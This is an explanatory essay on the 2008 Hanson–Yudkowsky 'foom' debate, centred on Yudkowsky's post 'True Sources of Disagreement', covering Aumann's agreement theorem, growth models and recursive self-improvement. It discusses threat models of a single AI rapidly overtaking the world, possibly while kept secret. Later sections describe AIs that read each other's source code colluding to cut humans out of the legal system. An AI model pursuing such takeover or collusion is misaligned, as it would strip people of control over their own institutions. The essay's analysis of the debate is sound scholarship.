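# Yudkowsky's "True Sources of Disagreement" and the cruxes of the Hanson–Yudkowsky foom debate

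## The debate up to 7 December 2008, and why its authors expected to agree

The Hanson–Yudkowsky foom debate was an exchange of blog posts in late 2008 between the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky about whether a single AI could improve itself so fast that it overtook the rest of the world. The posts appeared on Overcoming Bias, a blog about errors in human reasoning that Hanson had started in November 2006, with Yudkowsky as a co-blogger. Carl Shulman and James Miller contributed guest posts. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) later collected the series as an ebook. Both men accepted a theorem under which two honest reasoners should not knowingly go on disagreeing, yet they still disagreed. On 8 December Yudkowsky posted his guess at the reason in "True Sources of Disagreement".

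In the debate, "foom" means a fast, local jump in one AI's capability that leaves it far ahead of everything else. Yudkowsky's proposed mechanism was recursive self-improvement, in which an AI's improvements to itself make it better at finding further improvements. He credited the idea to the mathematician I. J. Good. A takeoff is local if the rapid growth stays inside one project or system rather than spreading across an economy. "Em" is Hanson's term for a whole-brain emulation, a human mind copied into software.

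On 18 November Hanson listed what he took to be the views he and Yudkowsky shared: machine intelligence would probably arrive within a century, its impact and risk would be almost unprecedented, and some people should already be working on how to make it friendly. They differed modestly over whether ems or hand-coded AI would come first. They differed much more over the chance that one hand-coded AI would go, suddenly and without warning, from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put it below 1% and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10%.

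### Two pictures of the next jump

Hanson worked from the long record of growth. He counted perhaps four times when a faster mode of growth had appeared with little warning: animal brains about 600 million years ago, humans about 2 million years ago, farming about 10,000 years ago and industry about 200 years ago. Going by those precedents, he thought the next transition would take a few years at most and leave the economy doubling every week to month, though he saw a quarter to a half chance that the pattern would not continue roughly as before. Although he expected a fast transition, he doubted that one project would keep the gains to itself.

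Hanson's test case was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build tools that would help build better tools. Engelbart's team later gave the public its first look at a computer mouse, along with hypertext and video conferencing. Hanson thought that if any small group was going to pull far ahead of the rest of the economy, it should have been that one, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. He thought this happened because useful tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. He expected brain emulations, or ems, to arrive before hand-coded AI, because trend projections put ems two to six decades off, while most older AI researchers thought hand-coding would take many decades to succeed.

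At a conference in Oxford, Hanson surprised Yudkowsky by suggesting that he fit his view to growth curves, which Yudkowsky had never thought of doing. Yudkowsky reasoned from optimisation, by which he meant the power to hit a small target in a very large space of possibilities. A car is such a target, since almost any other arrangement of its atoms would not work as a vehicle. He argued that for most of Earth's history, the process doing the searching hardly changed. Natural selection produced cats without being redesigned by them, and human brains produced science, which has not yet redesigned the brain.

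An AI that could rewrite its own design would end that separation, and Yudkowsky used a wheelbarrow as a rough analogy for the result. The distance a labourer pushes it grows linearly at constant speed, but exponentially if the speed is proportional to the distance already covered. Adding the same feedback to a process that was already accelerating would make it grow even faster. From this he claimed only a qualitative forecast, that an AI below some threshold gets nowhere and one above it fooms. He also doubted that AIs of different designs could easily trade what they had learned, so he expected the gains to stay with whichever one got there first.

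### Why disagreement needed explaining

The theorem comes from *Agreeing to Disagree*, a four-page paper in which the game theorist Aumann (1976) proved that if two people have the same prior, and their posteriors for some event are common knowledge, then those posteriors are equal. A prior is the probability a person starts with, before seeing any evidence of their own, and a posterior is the probability they hold afterwards. Common knowledge requires each person to know the other's probability, know that the other knows theirs, know that the other knows that they know, and so on without end. The result also assumes ideal Bayesian reasoning, in which each person moves from prior to posterior exactly as the rules of probability require.

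The intuition is that another reasoner's opinion is a summary of evidence. *Are Disagreements Honest?* (Cowen and Hanson 2004) illustrates this with John and Mary, who hear a noise and look out of different windows at the same car speeding away. John thinks it was an old tan Ford, and Mary thinks it was a newer brown Chevy. If Mary believes that John wants the truth and would agree with her if he had seen what she saw, she can infer from his different answer that he noticed something she missed. She has no good reason to give her own glimpse more weight just because it was hers. If she has better eyesight, she can give her view more weight, but then John should give her view more weight too.

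Aumann's proof starts with two people who share one probability distribution p over all the ways the world might be. Each person's information divides these possibilities into cells, and the person knows only which cell contains the actual world. That person's probability for an event A is the share of the cell in which A holds, q = p(A ∩ cell) / p(cell). Let P be the smallest set of possibilities that both commonly know contains the actual world. P consists of whole cells for each person. Since person 1's probability is common knowledge, it has the same value q₁ in every one of person 1's cells in P, and adding up those cells gives p(A ∩ P) = q₁ · p(P). Adding up person 2's cells gives p(A ∩ P) = q₂ · p(P), so q₁ = q₂.

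Two people can know each other's probabilities for an event and still disagree. Aumann gives an example with four equally likely states, a, b, c and d, where the event holds in a and d. Person 1 can tell only whether the state is in {a, b} or {c, d}, and person 2 can tell only whether it is in {a, b, c} or is d. If the true state is a, person 1 gives the event a probability of 1/2, person 2 gives it 1/3, and each can work out the other's figure. But person 2 cannot rule out c, and in c person 1 would not know whether person 2's figure was 1/3 or 1. Person 2 therefore cannot be sure that person 1 knows the 1/3 figure, so the two figures are not common knowledge and can remain different.

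It is also impossible to tell from a probability alone how much evidence it is based on. In another of Aumann's examples, two people start with a uniform prior over a coin's bias, toss it privately, and announce probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3 for heads on the next throw. These probabilities are equally consistent with one toss each and with four tosses each (three heads and a tail for one person, three tails and a head for the other). If neither knows how many tosses the other had, they may not agree after one round of announcements, and Aumann's result implies that further rounds will continue until their probabilities are equal.

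The obvious way to avoid this conclusion is to deny the common prior. Hanson had made that harder for himself two years before the debate by arguing, in *Uncommon priors require origin disputes* (2006), that Bayesians who agree enough about where their priors came from must have the same priors. Aumann offered a different explanation for disagreement, that people who respect each other's intelligence may still suspect each other of systematic bias and so discount what they hear.

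Yudkowsky knew this literature well before 2008. In their paper, Cowen and Hanson thank him for comments, and Hal Finney (2006) presented the theorem to readers of Overcoming Bias in a December post, *Agreeing to Agree*. Finney wrote that respectful, honest and rational debaters cannot disagree on a factual matter once they know each other's opinions. This is looser than what Aumann proved, as the four-state case shows. Finney added that people who hear of the theorem tend to look for loopholes.

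Eight days into the run of posts that began on 12 November (he and Hanson had already clashed over the subject in June), Yudkowsky (2008) wrote in *Whence Your Abstractions?* that they both knew "that disagreement is not allowed" yet persistently disagreed. He reasoned that if the dispute had rested on points that were easy to put into words, discussing them would presumably have ended it, so he proposed to step back and look for the different sources of their intuitions. In a comment under Hanson's attempt to summarise the foom argument, he also acknowledged how poorly the agreement theorem's conditions held, remarking that each of them found it more obvious that the other was plain wrong than that the other was rational.

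### Hammers, hemlock and the quarrel over abstractions

By then the argument had shifted from AI to method, specifically which past cases can be used to reason about a new one. On 18 November Yudkowsky objected to "surface" reasoning, which for him included extending a trend past the point where its causes change. Human engineers produced Moore's Law, the steady growth in computing power, so extending it into a world where much faster minds do the engineering assumes that the engineers make no difference to the trend.

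Hanson replied the next day that the contrast between surface and depth was the wrong one. He argued that people always reason through abstractions, which drop some details to bring out others, and that the right details depend on the purpose. To work out how hard a hammer strikes, one needs its length and the mass of its head. To decide whether to hold it up in a lightning storm, one needs to know only that it is long and conducts electricity. A hammer and a mask might share a texture and a colour balance, which helps in judging them as wall art but not in estimating how hard they are to carry around. For the creation of machine minds, Hanson said, the suitable abstractions came from academic studies of innovation and economic growth, and in those terms the arrival of humans, the arrival of farming and the arrival of industry were relevantly similar events.

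Yudkowsky thought the dispute was over whether human brains, farming, industry and self-improving AI were similar. On 20 November he answered that an abstraction is a boundary drawn around things in order to predict them together, and that putting these four under one word assumes most of what Hanson was arguing for. He wanted to know where the boundary came from. One can predict that hemlock will kill Socrates from the deaths of other people who drank it or, without ever having seen a poisoning, from his biochemistry and the way coniine disrupts the junction between nerve and muscle. Yudkowsky thought that even the hammer list relied on this second, causal kind of reasoning. Hanson had named volume and mass as what matters in a toolkit, but anyone told about a thin ten-foot pin will add shape, because they picture trying to pack it.

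The hemlock example is less favourable to Yudkowsky than it looks. A reader called Aron complained under the post that it compared what a five-year-old might say with what a graduate might say, and that the real issue was how much one knows about the underlying mechanics. That seems right. The chemist can be confident about a poisoning nobody has witnessed because organic molecules have behaved predictably in many other settings, whereas Yudkowsky's account of optimisation had no such record. Hanson pressed the point in the comments, saying that thousands of researchers had vetted the growth literature's abstractions over decades by using them to understand other systems.

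On 3 December Hanson turned this into a rule, "test near, apply far". Companies often asked him whether prediction markets could forecast distant events. He said yes, but that the way to check was to try the markets on many similar forecasts over a short time and compare them with rival methods. He argued that new theories are far too easy to invent, so a theory should succeed where data are plentiful before anyone trusts it where data are scarce. Yudkowsky asked how someone following the rule would have handled the arrival of human intelligence, using only abstractions that could have been tested beforehand. Hanson conceded that some hypothetical observers might not have had enough evidence to do a decent job. This was a substantial concession, because Yudkowsky held that self-improving AI would be at least as novel as human intelligence had been.

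The next day Yudkowsky argued that past data usually fit many abstractions equally well, so a good fit does little to single out one of them. In growth theory, for example, some modellers assume that new ideas arise by combining old ones, say three at a time, so that N ideas yield N! / (3!(N − 3)!) candidates, or 161,700 when N is 100. They then note that there will always be more candidates than people to explore them, and as Yudkowsky read them, their forecasts use only this part of the story. Any other account with a surplus of ideas would therefore match the same history. He thought Moore's Law was just as ambiguous. The record could show computing power growing with time, with investment, or with the effort of researchers who think at a certain speed, and these readings give different predictions once the researchers themselves run on the chips.

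The comments under that post come closest to testing Hanson's standard directly. Yudkowsky asked what would have happened to Moore's Law if computers had been able to run human-equivalent researchers from 1970, and which vetted abstraction gave the answer. Hanson offered his own paper on economic growth with machine intelligence. Yudkowsky read it and found that it modelled machine labour as getting steadily cheaper but left out minds that think faster than people. He asked how many new assumptions one could add to a model before it stopped counting as vetted. Hanson defended his model by saying that the simplest standard models use a single quantity for labour, which already combines the number of workers with how fast each one thinks.

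Yudkowsky thought this lumping hid the whole issue, because putting a hundred times as many people on a project is not equivalent to giving one team a hundred times as long. Hanson allowed that a model could reasonably treat researchers' speed separately. He fairly complained that Yudkowsky was asking everyone to trust theories nobody else had tried. But vetting is a matter of degree, and Hanson's own model of an AI economy also went beyond the well-tested cases, so the rule of preferring vetted theories was not enough to determine which of them had gone too far.

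### "Is That Your True Rejection?"

On 6 December Yudkowsky again turned to a more general question, why people reject ideas. Strangers who disliked his views on superintelligence often told him that he had no PhD, but he doubted that this was what had moved them. He suspected that the idea had immediately struck them as science fiction or cultish, and that they had then looked for a justification and stopped at the missing degree. He used "true" reason to mean whatever had caused the rejection when it first happened, which may be quite different from the best reason a person could give. He cited Eric Drexler, who met similar objections to his vision of nanotechnology, spent six years writing up the technical details and earned a doctorate. As far as Yudkowsky had heard, the people who had demanded the doctorate did not change their minds.

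He then applied the thought to his dispute with Hanson. Both believed that two rationalists should not have common knowledge of a disagreement "unless something is very wrong". If a dispute outlasts the first exchange, he suggested, its real sources are probably hard to communicate or hard to expose, and he listed some candidates:

- sound scientific or mathematical knowledge that few people have
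- a long "inferential distance", meaning many steps of argument between what the listener already accepts and the conclusion
- intuitions that resist being put into words, perhaps because they come from a particular mental picture
- the outlook of a profession, which may have good reasons behind it
- patterns that someone recognises from experience
- sheer habit of thought
- an emotional stake in one answer
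- fear that an old mistake will come to light
- self-deception, out of pride or for some other personal gain

The third of these readily suggests Yudkowsky's folded curves, and the fourth suggests Hanson's growth economics. The items get more embarrassing further down the list, and Yudkowsky suggested handling them differently. He thought it acceptable to ask openly whether an opponent's stated reason is the real one, or whether it comes from an intuition or a professional outlook. He would leave the items near the bottom for opponents to consider privately, because in his experience public psychoanalysis ruins a conversation very fast.

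Hanson replied in the comments that there need not be one true objection, since many factors can affect an estimate. He added that these can certainly include a doctorate and what people with doctorates say after reviewing a claim. Two days later, in "True Sources of Disagreement", Yudkowsky looked for the hidden sources of his dispute with Hanson.

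## What the post of 8 December argued, and Hanson's answer on abstraction

"True Sources of Disagreement" opens with Yudkowsky's view that each party to a disagreement must dig out the reasons for their own beliefs, because it is very hard to see inside someone else's head. The day before, he had worn himself out on a walk trying to do this for his beliefs about how much of the AI problem comes down to large insights and how much is unavoidable detail. He kept asking what he thought he knew and why he thought he knew it.

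Yudkowsky then guessed anyway that the dispute came mostly from Hanson's models. He did not report what he had found on the walk, though he promised at least two more posts on what he had learned. The post therefore contains much more about what bothered him in Hanson's reasoning than about why he himself expected large insights.

### The complaint about black boxes

Yudkowsky was bothered that Hanson's models seemed full of sealed black boxes. Each box is roughly a human being, except that it costs less to build, teach and run, so there are more of them. None of them is faster, let alone smarter. In such a world the cost of labour falls with Moore's Law and the economy doubles every month instead of every sixteen years, but life is otherwise much the same. Yudkowsky thought this had "a distinctly economic zeitgeist". He admitted that he, in turn, habitually looked inside the box and rarely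 thought about more than one box at a time.

Hanson corrected Yudkowsky in the comments. He had explicitly discussed communities of faster ems, and his guess for the doubling time was a week to a month, not six months. Yudkowsky had taken the longer figure from one of Hanson's papers, and he changed the text. Hanson added that any model of minds must leave out detail to forecast world trends. Most critics say economists ignore too much about human beings, so he asked what excess human detail Yudkowsky thought they kept. But Yudkowsky's objection was that the models held the contents of the box fixed, which even a model with very little detail can do.

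His case for opening the box starts with hardware. He wrote that neurons run at less than a millionth of the speed of transistors and send signals at less than a millionth of the speed of light. They also give off about a million times as much heat per synaptic operation as the theoretical minimum for a one-bit operation at room temperature. He concluded that it should be physically possible to run a brain a million times faster without shrinking or cooling it.

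The speed figures are correct, since a 2 GHz processor runs ten million cycles for each cycle of a 200 Hz neuron, but they only set an upper limit on speed. Yudkowsky put the brain at a hundred trillion computing elements. A single 2 GHz core that handled one element per cycle would need about fourteen hours to update them all once, and it would take five million such cores to update them all a hundred times a second. Purpose-built hardware could do far better, but comparing neurons with transistors doesn't show when anyone could design or afford it.

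Yudkowsky thought the brain's software was no closer to its limits. Evolution produces poor designs, such as the backwards retina, and people struggle with even simple reasoning problems. He also argued that humans are about the least intelligent creatures that could build a technological civilisation, because if a smaller change to a chimpanzee had been enough, civilisation would have begun at that lower level of intelligence. This is a good reason to expect that intelligence could go far beyond the human level, but it is little evidence of how hard it would be to get there.

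Yudkowsky uses the chimpanzee comparison to fill that gap. A chimpanzee's brain has a quarter of the volume of a human's, but four chimpanzees do not add up to one human. A chimpanzee also shares 95% of human DNA, by Yudkowsky's figure, and cannot understand 95% of what a human can. The comparison works well against anyone who thinks that numbers can replace design. It is much weaker as a measurement of what a bigger or better brain adds, because size, wiring and language all changed, and language let each generation learn from all the earlier ones. Yudkowsky later treated this as an open problem. The outline in *New report*, his 2013 announcement of a longer paper, has one part on how much of the gap between chimpanzees and humans to credit to individual intelligence and how much to a one-time gain. It also attributes most of the difference between modern humans and *Australopithecus* to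 better software, which makes brain volume a poor guide on its own.

He concluded from these cases that progress scales by different laws with population, time, brain size and mind design. The difference between population and time had already come up in the dispute over how Hanson's models count labour. *Lone Genius Bias and Returns on Additional Researchers*, a later post responding to Yudkowsky, accepts that research scales better with time than with the number of researchers, since doubling the researchers on a problem rarely halves the time it takes, but disputes the size of the gap. Yudkowsky had suggested that science might be limited by the number of steps that must be done in sequence, in which case extra researchers would eventually add nothing. *Lone Genius Bias* gives more weight to the idea that the problems have been getting harder.

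Hanson objected that companies such as Intel trade off a worker's speed, meaning hours per week, against salary and experience, so a model in which Intel cares only about speed "misses an awful lot". That is true for the workers Intel can hire, but their hours differ by a factor of about two, and Yudkowsky was talking about factors of thousands or millions.

Yudkowsky was also annoyed by the word "weeks". Hanson had summarised him, in italics, as guessing that a single AI could go from weak and unnoticed to taking over the world within a few weeks. Yudkowsky replied that a 2 GHz processor core can perform about 10^15 operations one after another in a week (2 billion a second for 604,800 seconds is 1.2 × 10^15). A neuron taking 200 steps a second would need about 190,000 years to perform as many.

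The conversion shows that a week is short only by human standards, but it does not make the forecast more likely. An ordinary computer in 2008 performed about 6 × 10^16 serial operations in a year without becoming any smarter, so the count means little without knowing how many operations the job needs. Yudkowsky granted part of this when he wrote that the brain's inefficiency at producing insights was harder to understand than clock speeds.

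### Researchers who run on their own chips

Yudkowsky illustrates what opening the box does to a growth curve with a model from "Sustained Strong Recursion", which he had published three days before the post. In that model, the engineers who design computer chips and everyone else in the economy are uploads running on those chips.

The model starts from an idealised Moore's Law in which computing speed is s = e^t. Yudkowsky had already argued that the record cannot show whether t is calendar time or the time researchers spend thinking, since the two have always gone together. They separate once the researchers run on the chips. Let y be the amount of time the researchers have experienced. Their chips have then reached speed e^y, and since they live at the speed of their chips, their experienced time also passes at that rate:

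dy/dt = e^y, which gives y = −ln(C − t)

C is a constant set by the starting point, and y goes to infinity as t approaches C. The solution is correct because its derivative, 1/(C − t), equals e^y.

The summary in the 8 December post is loose, because it uses y for computing power in y = e^t and then keeps the letter when it writes dy/dt = e^y. The second equation is right only if y is experienced time, or equivalently the natural logarithm of computing power. If y is the power itself, the same story gives dy/dt = y². One factor of y is ordinary exponential growth, and the other is there because the researchers now think y times as fast. Starting from a power of 1, the solution is 1/(1 − t). If ordinary chips double in speed every eighteen months, one unit of t is about 26 months, and the two curves compare like this:

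| Time elapsed | Human researchers, e^t | Researchers on their own chips, 1/(1 − t) |
|---|---|---|
| t = 0.5 (13 months) | 1.6 | 2 |
| t = 0.9 (23 months) | 2.5 | 10 |
| t = 0.99 (just under 26 months) | 2.7 | 100 |
| t = 4.6 (10 years) | 100 | no value, as the curve has already gone to infinity |

Read literally, with y as power, the post's equation would reach infinity at t = 0.37, or after about ten months, and nothing in the story supports that. Yudkowsky's description in words is slower than the equation because it gives the researchers new chips only at the end of each doubling. In that description, speeds double after eighteen months and again after nine, which adds up to 36 months if the pattern continues.

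Yudkowsky did not believe the curve would reach infinity. He said it would hold only for as long as Moore's Law would have held anyway. If human engineers would have been stuck for ten years at some point, the uploads would be stuck for ten years of their own time, which is less than four days at a thousand times human speed. He judged the strength of a feedback loop by how much the engineers' rate of progress would change if they had older or newer computers. He guessed that ten-year-old computers would lengthen the doubling time for Intel's human engineers from eighteen months to nineteen, and that computers from ten years in the future would shorten it to seventeen. If the uploads received chips from six doublings ahead, their growth rate would rise by a factor of 64.

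The model's most questionable assumption is that everything else speeds up along with the engineers' thinking. Chip-making involves physical processes that faster thinking does not accelerate. Yudkowsky allowed for this by saying that if sensors and manipulators are the bottleneck, the equation should use their rate of progress instead. The model also gives no reason to expect one AI to outpace everyone else, because the whole civilisation moves onto the chips and accelerates together. Finally, it covers only faster minds. Yudkowsky offered no equation for smarter minds, which he thought were the interesting part.

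### Hanson's growth paper and the demand for vetting

Yudkowsky compared this model with one of Hanson's because Hanson kept objecting that Yudkowsky's abstractions were unvetted. Yudkowsky accepted that untested abstractions tend to fail, but he doubted that Hanson was applying the rule evenly.

The paper was the ten-year-old one that Hanson had offered Yudkowsky in the earlier comments. Hanson (1998) announced it to a mailing list on 30 September 1998, in *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence*. Yudkowsky (1998) replied the next day that he would leave aside his "personal objections" and warned that growth this fast would bring incredibly destructive wars. Hanson (1998) could not see how that was an objection, since he had predicted changes in growth, wages and population, and wars were compatible with all of them.

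In Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, as he later titled it, output Y comes from a standard production function:

Y = A · L^α · K^β · M^γ

A is the general level of technology, L is labour, M is ordinary computers and K is all other capital. The exponents measure how much each input matters. Machine intelligence enters through L = H + U, where H is human labour and U is the labour of machines that can replace humans. This is the clearest example of Yudkowsky's black box, since the model counts a machine worker as one more unit of labour.

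While computers are expensive, nobody builds such machines and U is zero. Once they are cheap enough to be worth building, their numbers grow as fast as demand requires. The steady growth rate of output is then

g = (a + αh + γc) / (1 − β − γ)

where a is the growth rate of general technology, h is that of the human population, and c is the rate at which computer prices fall. Hanson used 1% for a, 1.5% for h and a halving of prices every two years, which makes c about 35%. With α = 0.25, β = 0.5 and γ = 0.02, output grows by 4.3% a year and doubles every 16 years. When machines take over the work, labour's 0.25 moves across to computers, so α drops to 0 and γ rises to 0.27. Growth jumps to 45% a year, and output doubles every 18 months. With somewhat higher exponents the doubling time falls below six months.

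Nearly all of that jump comes from giving more weight to c, which never changes. Computer prices keep halving every two years even after a huge number of machine workers arrive, as though none of them did chip research. In terms of Yudkowsky's model, Hanson had assumed that Moore's Law runs on calendar time, which the historical record supports no better than the alternative.

Hanson replied in the comments that he had made Moore's Law depend on the rest of the economy, through "learning by doing". One variation in the paper does this by letting technology improve with accumulated production. In that variation, lowering labour's exponent from 0.25 to 0.241 cuts the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months. At 0.24 steady growth is no longer possible, and growth in the model keeps accelerating. Hanson set the variation aside to stay conservative. His correction was fair, because Yudkowsky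 had described the paper's Moore's Law as imposed from outside, but it helped Yudkowsky's case more than his own. Hanson's method also produced runaway growth once progress in computing could drive further progress, even without faster or smarter minds, though again this growth was across a whole economy.

Yudkowsky asked readers to ignore the two models' conclusions, and the fact that one looked more impressive to economics journals, and to compare how far past experience constrained the mathematics in each. Nobody had used either kind of model before. Both described a world nobody had seen, and he expected most economists to dismiss both. He thought Hanson's model was at best equal to his own on this test, and that his own might be better because it was simpler and added fewer new quantities.

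That seems about half right. Economists have fitted production functions like Hanson's to human economies for decades, and Yudkowsky's equation has no comparable record. But Hanson's dramatic numbers come from treating machines as extra workers and holding the fall in prices constant, and the record of human economies is not a test of those steps. Yudkowsky's challenge therefore rebuts the claim that Hanson's model was vetted and his own was not, but it gives no positive reason to believe his own.

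Yudkowsky then returned to his question from two days earlier and asked Hanson directly whether his true rejection was a rule against unvetted abstractions, applied to everyone alike. The alternative was that Hanson disliked Yudkowsky's premises and conclusions for other reasons, which might well be valid, and so demanded more proof from him. Yudkowsky's argument was about what happens when someone redesigns the agents, so he had little left to discuss if lack of precedent ruled that out. He would not accept the rejection because he expected it to exclude whatever would matter most in the future.

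Here Yudkowsky tried to take Hanson's view into account but ran into a claim he felt sure was false. He wrote that the world had "shattered" twice, with the first replicator and again with human intelligence. He could not make himself believe that it would stay intact when minds became thousands of times faster and their design changed more than it had between chimpanzees and humans.

### Who should judge a growth model

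Hanson answered that most readers of the blog could not tell which model was better vetted, and that the best judges were the specialists behind the growth literature. He added that he had also given more detailed reasons for finding Yudkowsky's model unsatisfactory, but he did not name a hidden reason.

Yudkowsky did not object to the detailed reasons, but he found the appeal to vetting impossible to engage with unless he could ask members of that community which specific pieces they considered vetted, and on what evidence. Even then he would not necessarily trust them, since their professional experience was entirely about humans. He suggested asking James Miller, a guest contributor to the blog. Hanson doubted that Miller had done much research on growth and proposed his colleague Garett Jones, who specialised in intelligence and growth. Yudkowsky asked whether Hanson and Jones had already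 discussed the question, because he himself would not offer as a referee someone whose opinions he had already influenced. Hanson said that Jones had seen and liked the growth paper but that they had never talked about Yudkowsky's concepts. Hanson and Yudkowsky settled on an email from Jones, and the published thread ends there.

One email would not have decided much, because the specialists' authority is strongest where they have data, and the argument was over how far it extends beyond that data. Growth economists eventually took up the question. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones asked whether AI could cause massive increases in growth rates or even a singularity, under what conditions, and whether those conditions were plausible. They also asked how AI would affect the production of ideas, which Hanson's main model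 holds fixed.

### Hanson's defence of simple agents

Hanson answered more fully on 9 December, in *Are AIs Homo Economicus?*. People who disliked economists' conclusions about rent control or tariffs had often complained to him that the models made false assumptions. He replied, as he had with the hammer, that the right details depend on the purpose. Physicists treat masses as points and surfaces as frictionless until they have a reason not to. Economists likewise start with people who are identical, live forever, know everything and make no mental mistakes. He found it odd to hear these agents called too human, because to a first approximation economists cannot tell whether their models describe humans or AIs.

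He did suggest ways to describe AIs better. Like ems, they could copy themselves, save backups and run at various speeds. They might also buy and sell parts of minds, or open their minds to inspection to prove they were honest or would keep a commitment.

Yudkowsky agreed that AIs would resemble economic agents more than humans do. He said the main thing Hanson's picture still lacked was AIs' ability to expand their own brains and redesign their own software, which he expected to bring much steeper returns than greater speed, let alone greater numbers. Hanson answered that his picture already included this, because economists assume that every product can improve in cost and performance, and they have many detailed models of how that happens. He counted bigger hardware and better software as improvements in the mind parts that AIs would trade. How easily anyone could improve those parts,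 and how much that would raise a mind's productivity, was, he said, "exactly the debate we've been having".

This is Hanson's best reply to the black-box complaint, since it shows that economics can describe a mind that changes. But he also concedes a lot by making it, because if everything depends on how easily minds improve and how much that adds, the growth literature supplies the form of the answer and someone still has to look inside the box to find the numbers. Most products also don't design their successors, so a model that treats AIs as products has to add that feedback loop. When Hanson's own paper included a version of it, the model no longer produced steady growth.

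Economists have since questioned whether one model fits both humans and AIs. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) argues against relabelling the humans in existing models as AIs, partly because there is too little evidence about how AI agents behave. It cites work that disputes whether language models have stable preferences, and notes that there has been little study of whether their beliefs are stable or well calibrated. This supports Yudkowsky's suspicion of relabelled humans, though his own concern was how capable the agents might become.

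### War, law and Cyc

Near the end of the post, Yudkowsky listed other points on which he and Hanson probably disagreed. Hanson had described the effort to build a Friendly AI, meaning one that reliably cares about human welfare, as "total war" that was harmful even to discuss, and the finished product as "a God to rule us all". Yudkowsky thought Hanson must be picturing a very different outcome from the one Yudkowsky intended, and that this probably caused some of the emotion in the dispute. Hanson was worried partly about how others would react, and had written the day before the post that most people who thought such a project could succeed would see it as an act of war, however benevolent its builders said the AI would be.

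The second item concerned a world where AIs with all sorts of motives do most of the work. Hanson thought existing laws would keep humans safe there, because the AIs would not want to endanger institutions they also relied on to keep the peace among themselves. Yudkowsky expected something far worse, and admitted that others could suspect him of being emotionally unwilling to accept Hanson's future.

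They argued the point further under Hanson's post of 9 December. Hanson said economists understood very well how purely selfish creatures cooperate, though this took somewhat more policing. Yudkowsky replied that this frightened him, because AIs that could watch all their investments at once and read the source code of their advisers would have no trouble cooperating to cut humans out of the legal system. A reader whom Hanson addressed as Cameron sympathised with an economist being told that his agents were too human, but wanted extremely strong arguments before trusting human survival to old property rights. Hanson's argument requires both that AIs cooperate and that they cannot drop humans from the arrangement without putting the rest of it at risk. General models of selfish cooperation do not establish the second requirement.

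The last item was Cyc, a long-running project to give a computer common sense by entering vast numbers of facts and rules by hand. In one sentence, Yudkowsky took Hanson's admiration for Cyc as a sign that the two of them had extremely different views of how intelligence works. This disagreement bears directly on the question Yudkowsky had asked himself on his walk, because Cyc makes sense only if a great deal of intelligence is accumulated detail.

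## Recursion and locality: the replies of December 2008 and the evidence to 2026

Hanson gave his diagnosis of the disagreement a day before Yudkowsky did. In "Wrapping Up", posted on 7 December, he wrote that "the real sticking point seems to be locality", meaning whether one project could leave all the others behind.

### Architecture against content

Hanson distinguished a system's content, meaning its small modular features such as accumulated facts and skills, from its architecture, meaning its most important and least modular features. He imagined a large community of AI developers who sell to real customers, follow common standards and share much of their content. If AIs improve mainly by adding content, everyone draws on the same growing stock and nobody gets far ahead. A project could get far ahead only if architecture mattered much more than content and someone could find many powerful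 architectural insights in quick succession.

Hanson imagined a series of twenty deep insights, each of which doubled a system's effectiveness and so gave it just enough ability to find the next. Together they would multiply its effectiveness by 2^20, or about a million, which he thought was nowhere near enough to take over the world. He had also seen no sign of such a series in AI, where researchers kept recombining the same few architectural ideas.

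The two had touched on this in the comments under Yudkowsky's *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence*, a post criticising plans to build AI without understanding how intelligence works. Hanson wrote that some systems may just be a mass of details, and that anyone counting on future insights must ask how often they come and how many are needed. Yudkowsky answered that whether compact insights exist is a separate question from whether anyone will find them in a reasonable time. He is right, but a foom driven by insights requires both that such insights exist and that they are found in a reasonable time.

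Hanson's "What Core Argument?" followed on 10 December. He estimated that an AI going from unimportant to world-conquering in about a week would have to grow by more than twenty orders of magnitude, far beyond what most AI researchers or growth economists would expect. Twenty orders of magnitude is about 66 doublings, so his twenty insights would cover less than a third of them. He agreed that evolution's clumsiness suggests there are substantial architectural improvements to find, but argued that it doesn't show how much architecture contributes compared with content, or how easy it would be to find many such improvements quickly. He said he could tell that a car's bumper was too heavy without having any idea how to make a car.

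Yudkowsky replied that twenty orders of magnitude in a week sounded wrong, unless Hanson meant the last stage, after the AI had nanotechnology. He expected some years of work to bring an AI to a critical point, then two to six orders of magnitude of improvement from there to nanotechnology, then more. Hanson's twenty insights would be enough for the middle stage. But they were probably measuring different things. Hanson meant total capacity to do things, roughly economic product, and on that scale the world is about ten orders of magnitude larger than one person.

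Yudkowsky also argued that mind design does not run into diminishing returns before the human level, and that the brain's visible flaws leave room for improvement beyond it. He denied claiming that diminishing returns never set in. He thought the cognitive part of scientific work could be sped up at least a thousandfold, because so little of scientists' thinking goes into the key insights and the rest goes into red herrings and silly ideas. This estimate is weak because researchers usually have to follow a red herring to learn that it is one.

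The next day, in "What I Think, If Not Why", Yudkowsky listed his positions without defending them. He wrote that intelligence is the ability to learn many things rather than the knowledge of many things. He thought it depended mostly on architecture, and that architecture depended mostly on deep insight. He expected that once an AI could sustain its own improvement, it would climb to near the limits of its current hardware, probably well before it could write its own textbooks on AI. He added that his argument would still hold if the foom took two years rather than one week.

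Hanson pointed out that if such an AI became visible after one year, the world might have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that he was still talking about a local foom, and that keeping a project secure for two years was difficult but not unheard of. A slower foom is more plausible as a claim about growth, but it depends more on secrecy.

### How strong the loop has to be

Hanson also objected to the growth mathematics. Usually, he wrote, dozens of factors change together and many of them speed each other up, yet total growth is still exponential, with rare jumps to a faster rate. Anyone can get a curve that accelerates to infinity by picking two factors that help each other and leaving out diminishing returns. A real foom would require a feedback loop much stronger than what he called "contrary muting effects".

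A simple equation, offered here as an illustration and taken from neither man, shows how much depends on that strength. Let y be capability and let it grow at the rate

dy/dt = y^p

where p measures how strongly present capability feeds into further improvement. Starting from y = 1, the time needed to reach a level Y is (Y^(1−p) − 1) / (1 − p), or ln Y when p is exactly 1.

| Growth in capability | p = 2 | p = 1 | p = 0.5 |
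|---|---|---|---|
| 100 times | 0.99 | 4.6 | 18 |
| A million times (twenty doublings) | 1.0 | 14 | about 2,000 |
| Twenty orders of magnitude | 1.0 | 46 | about 20 billion |

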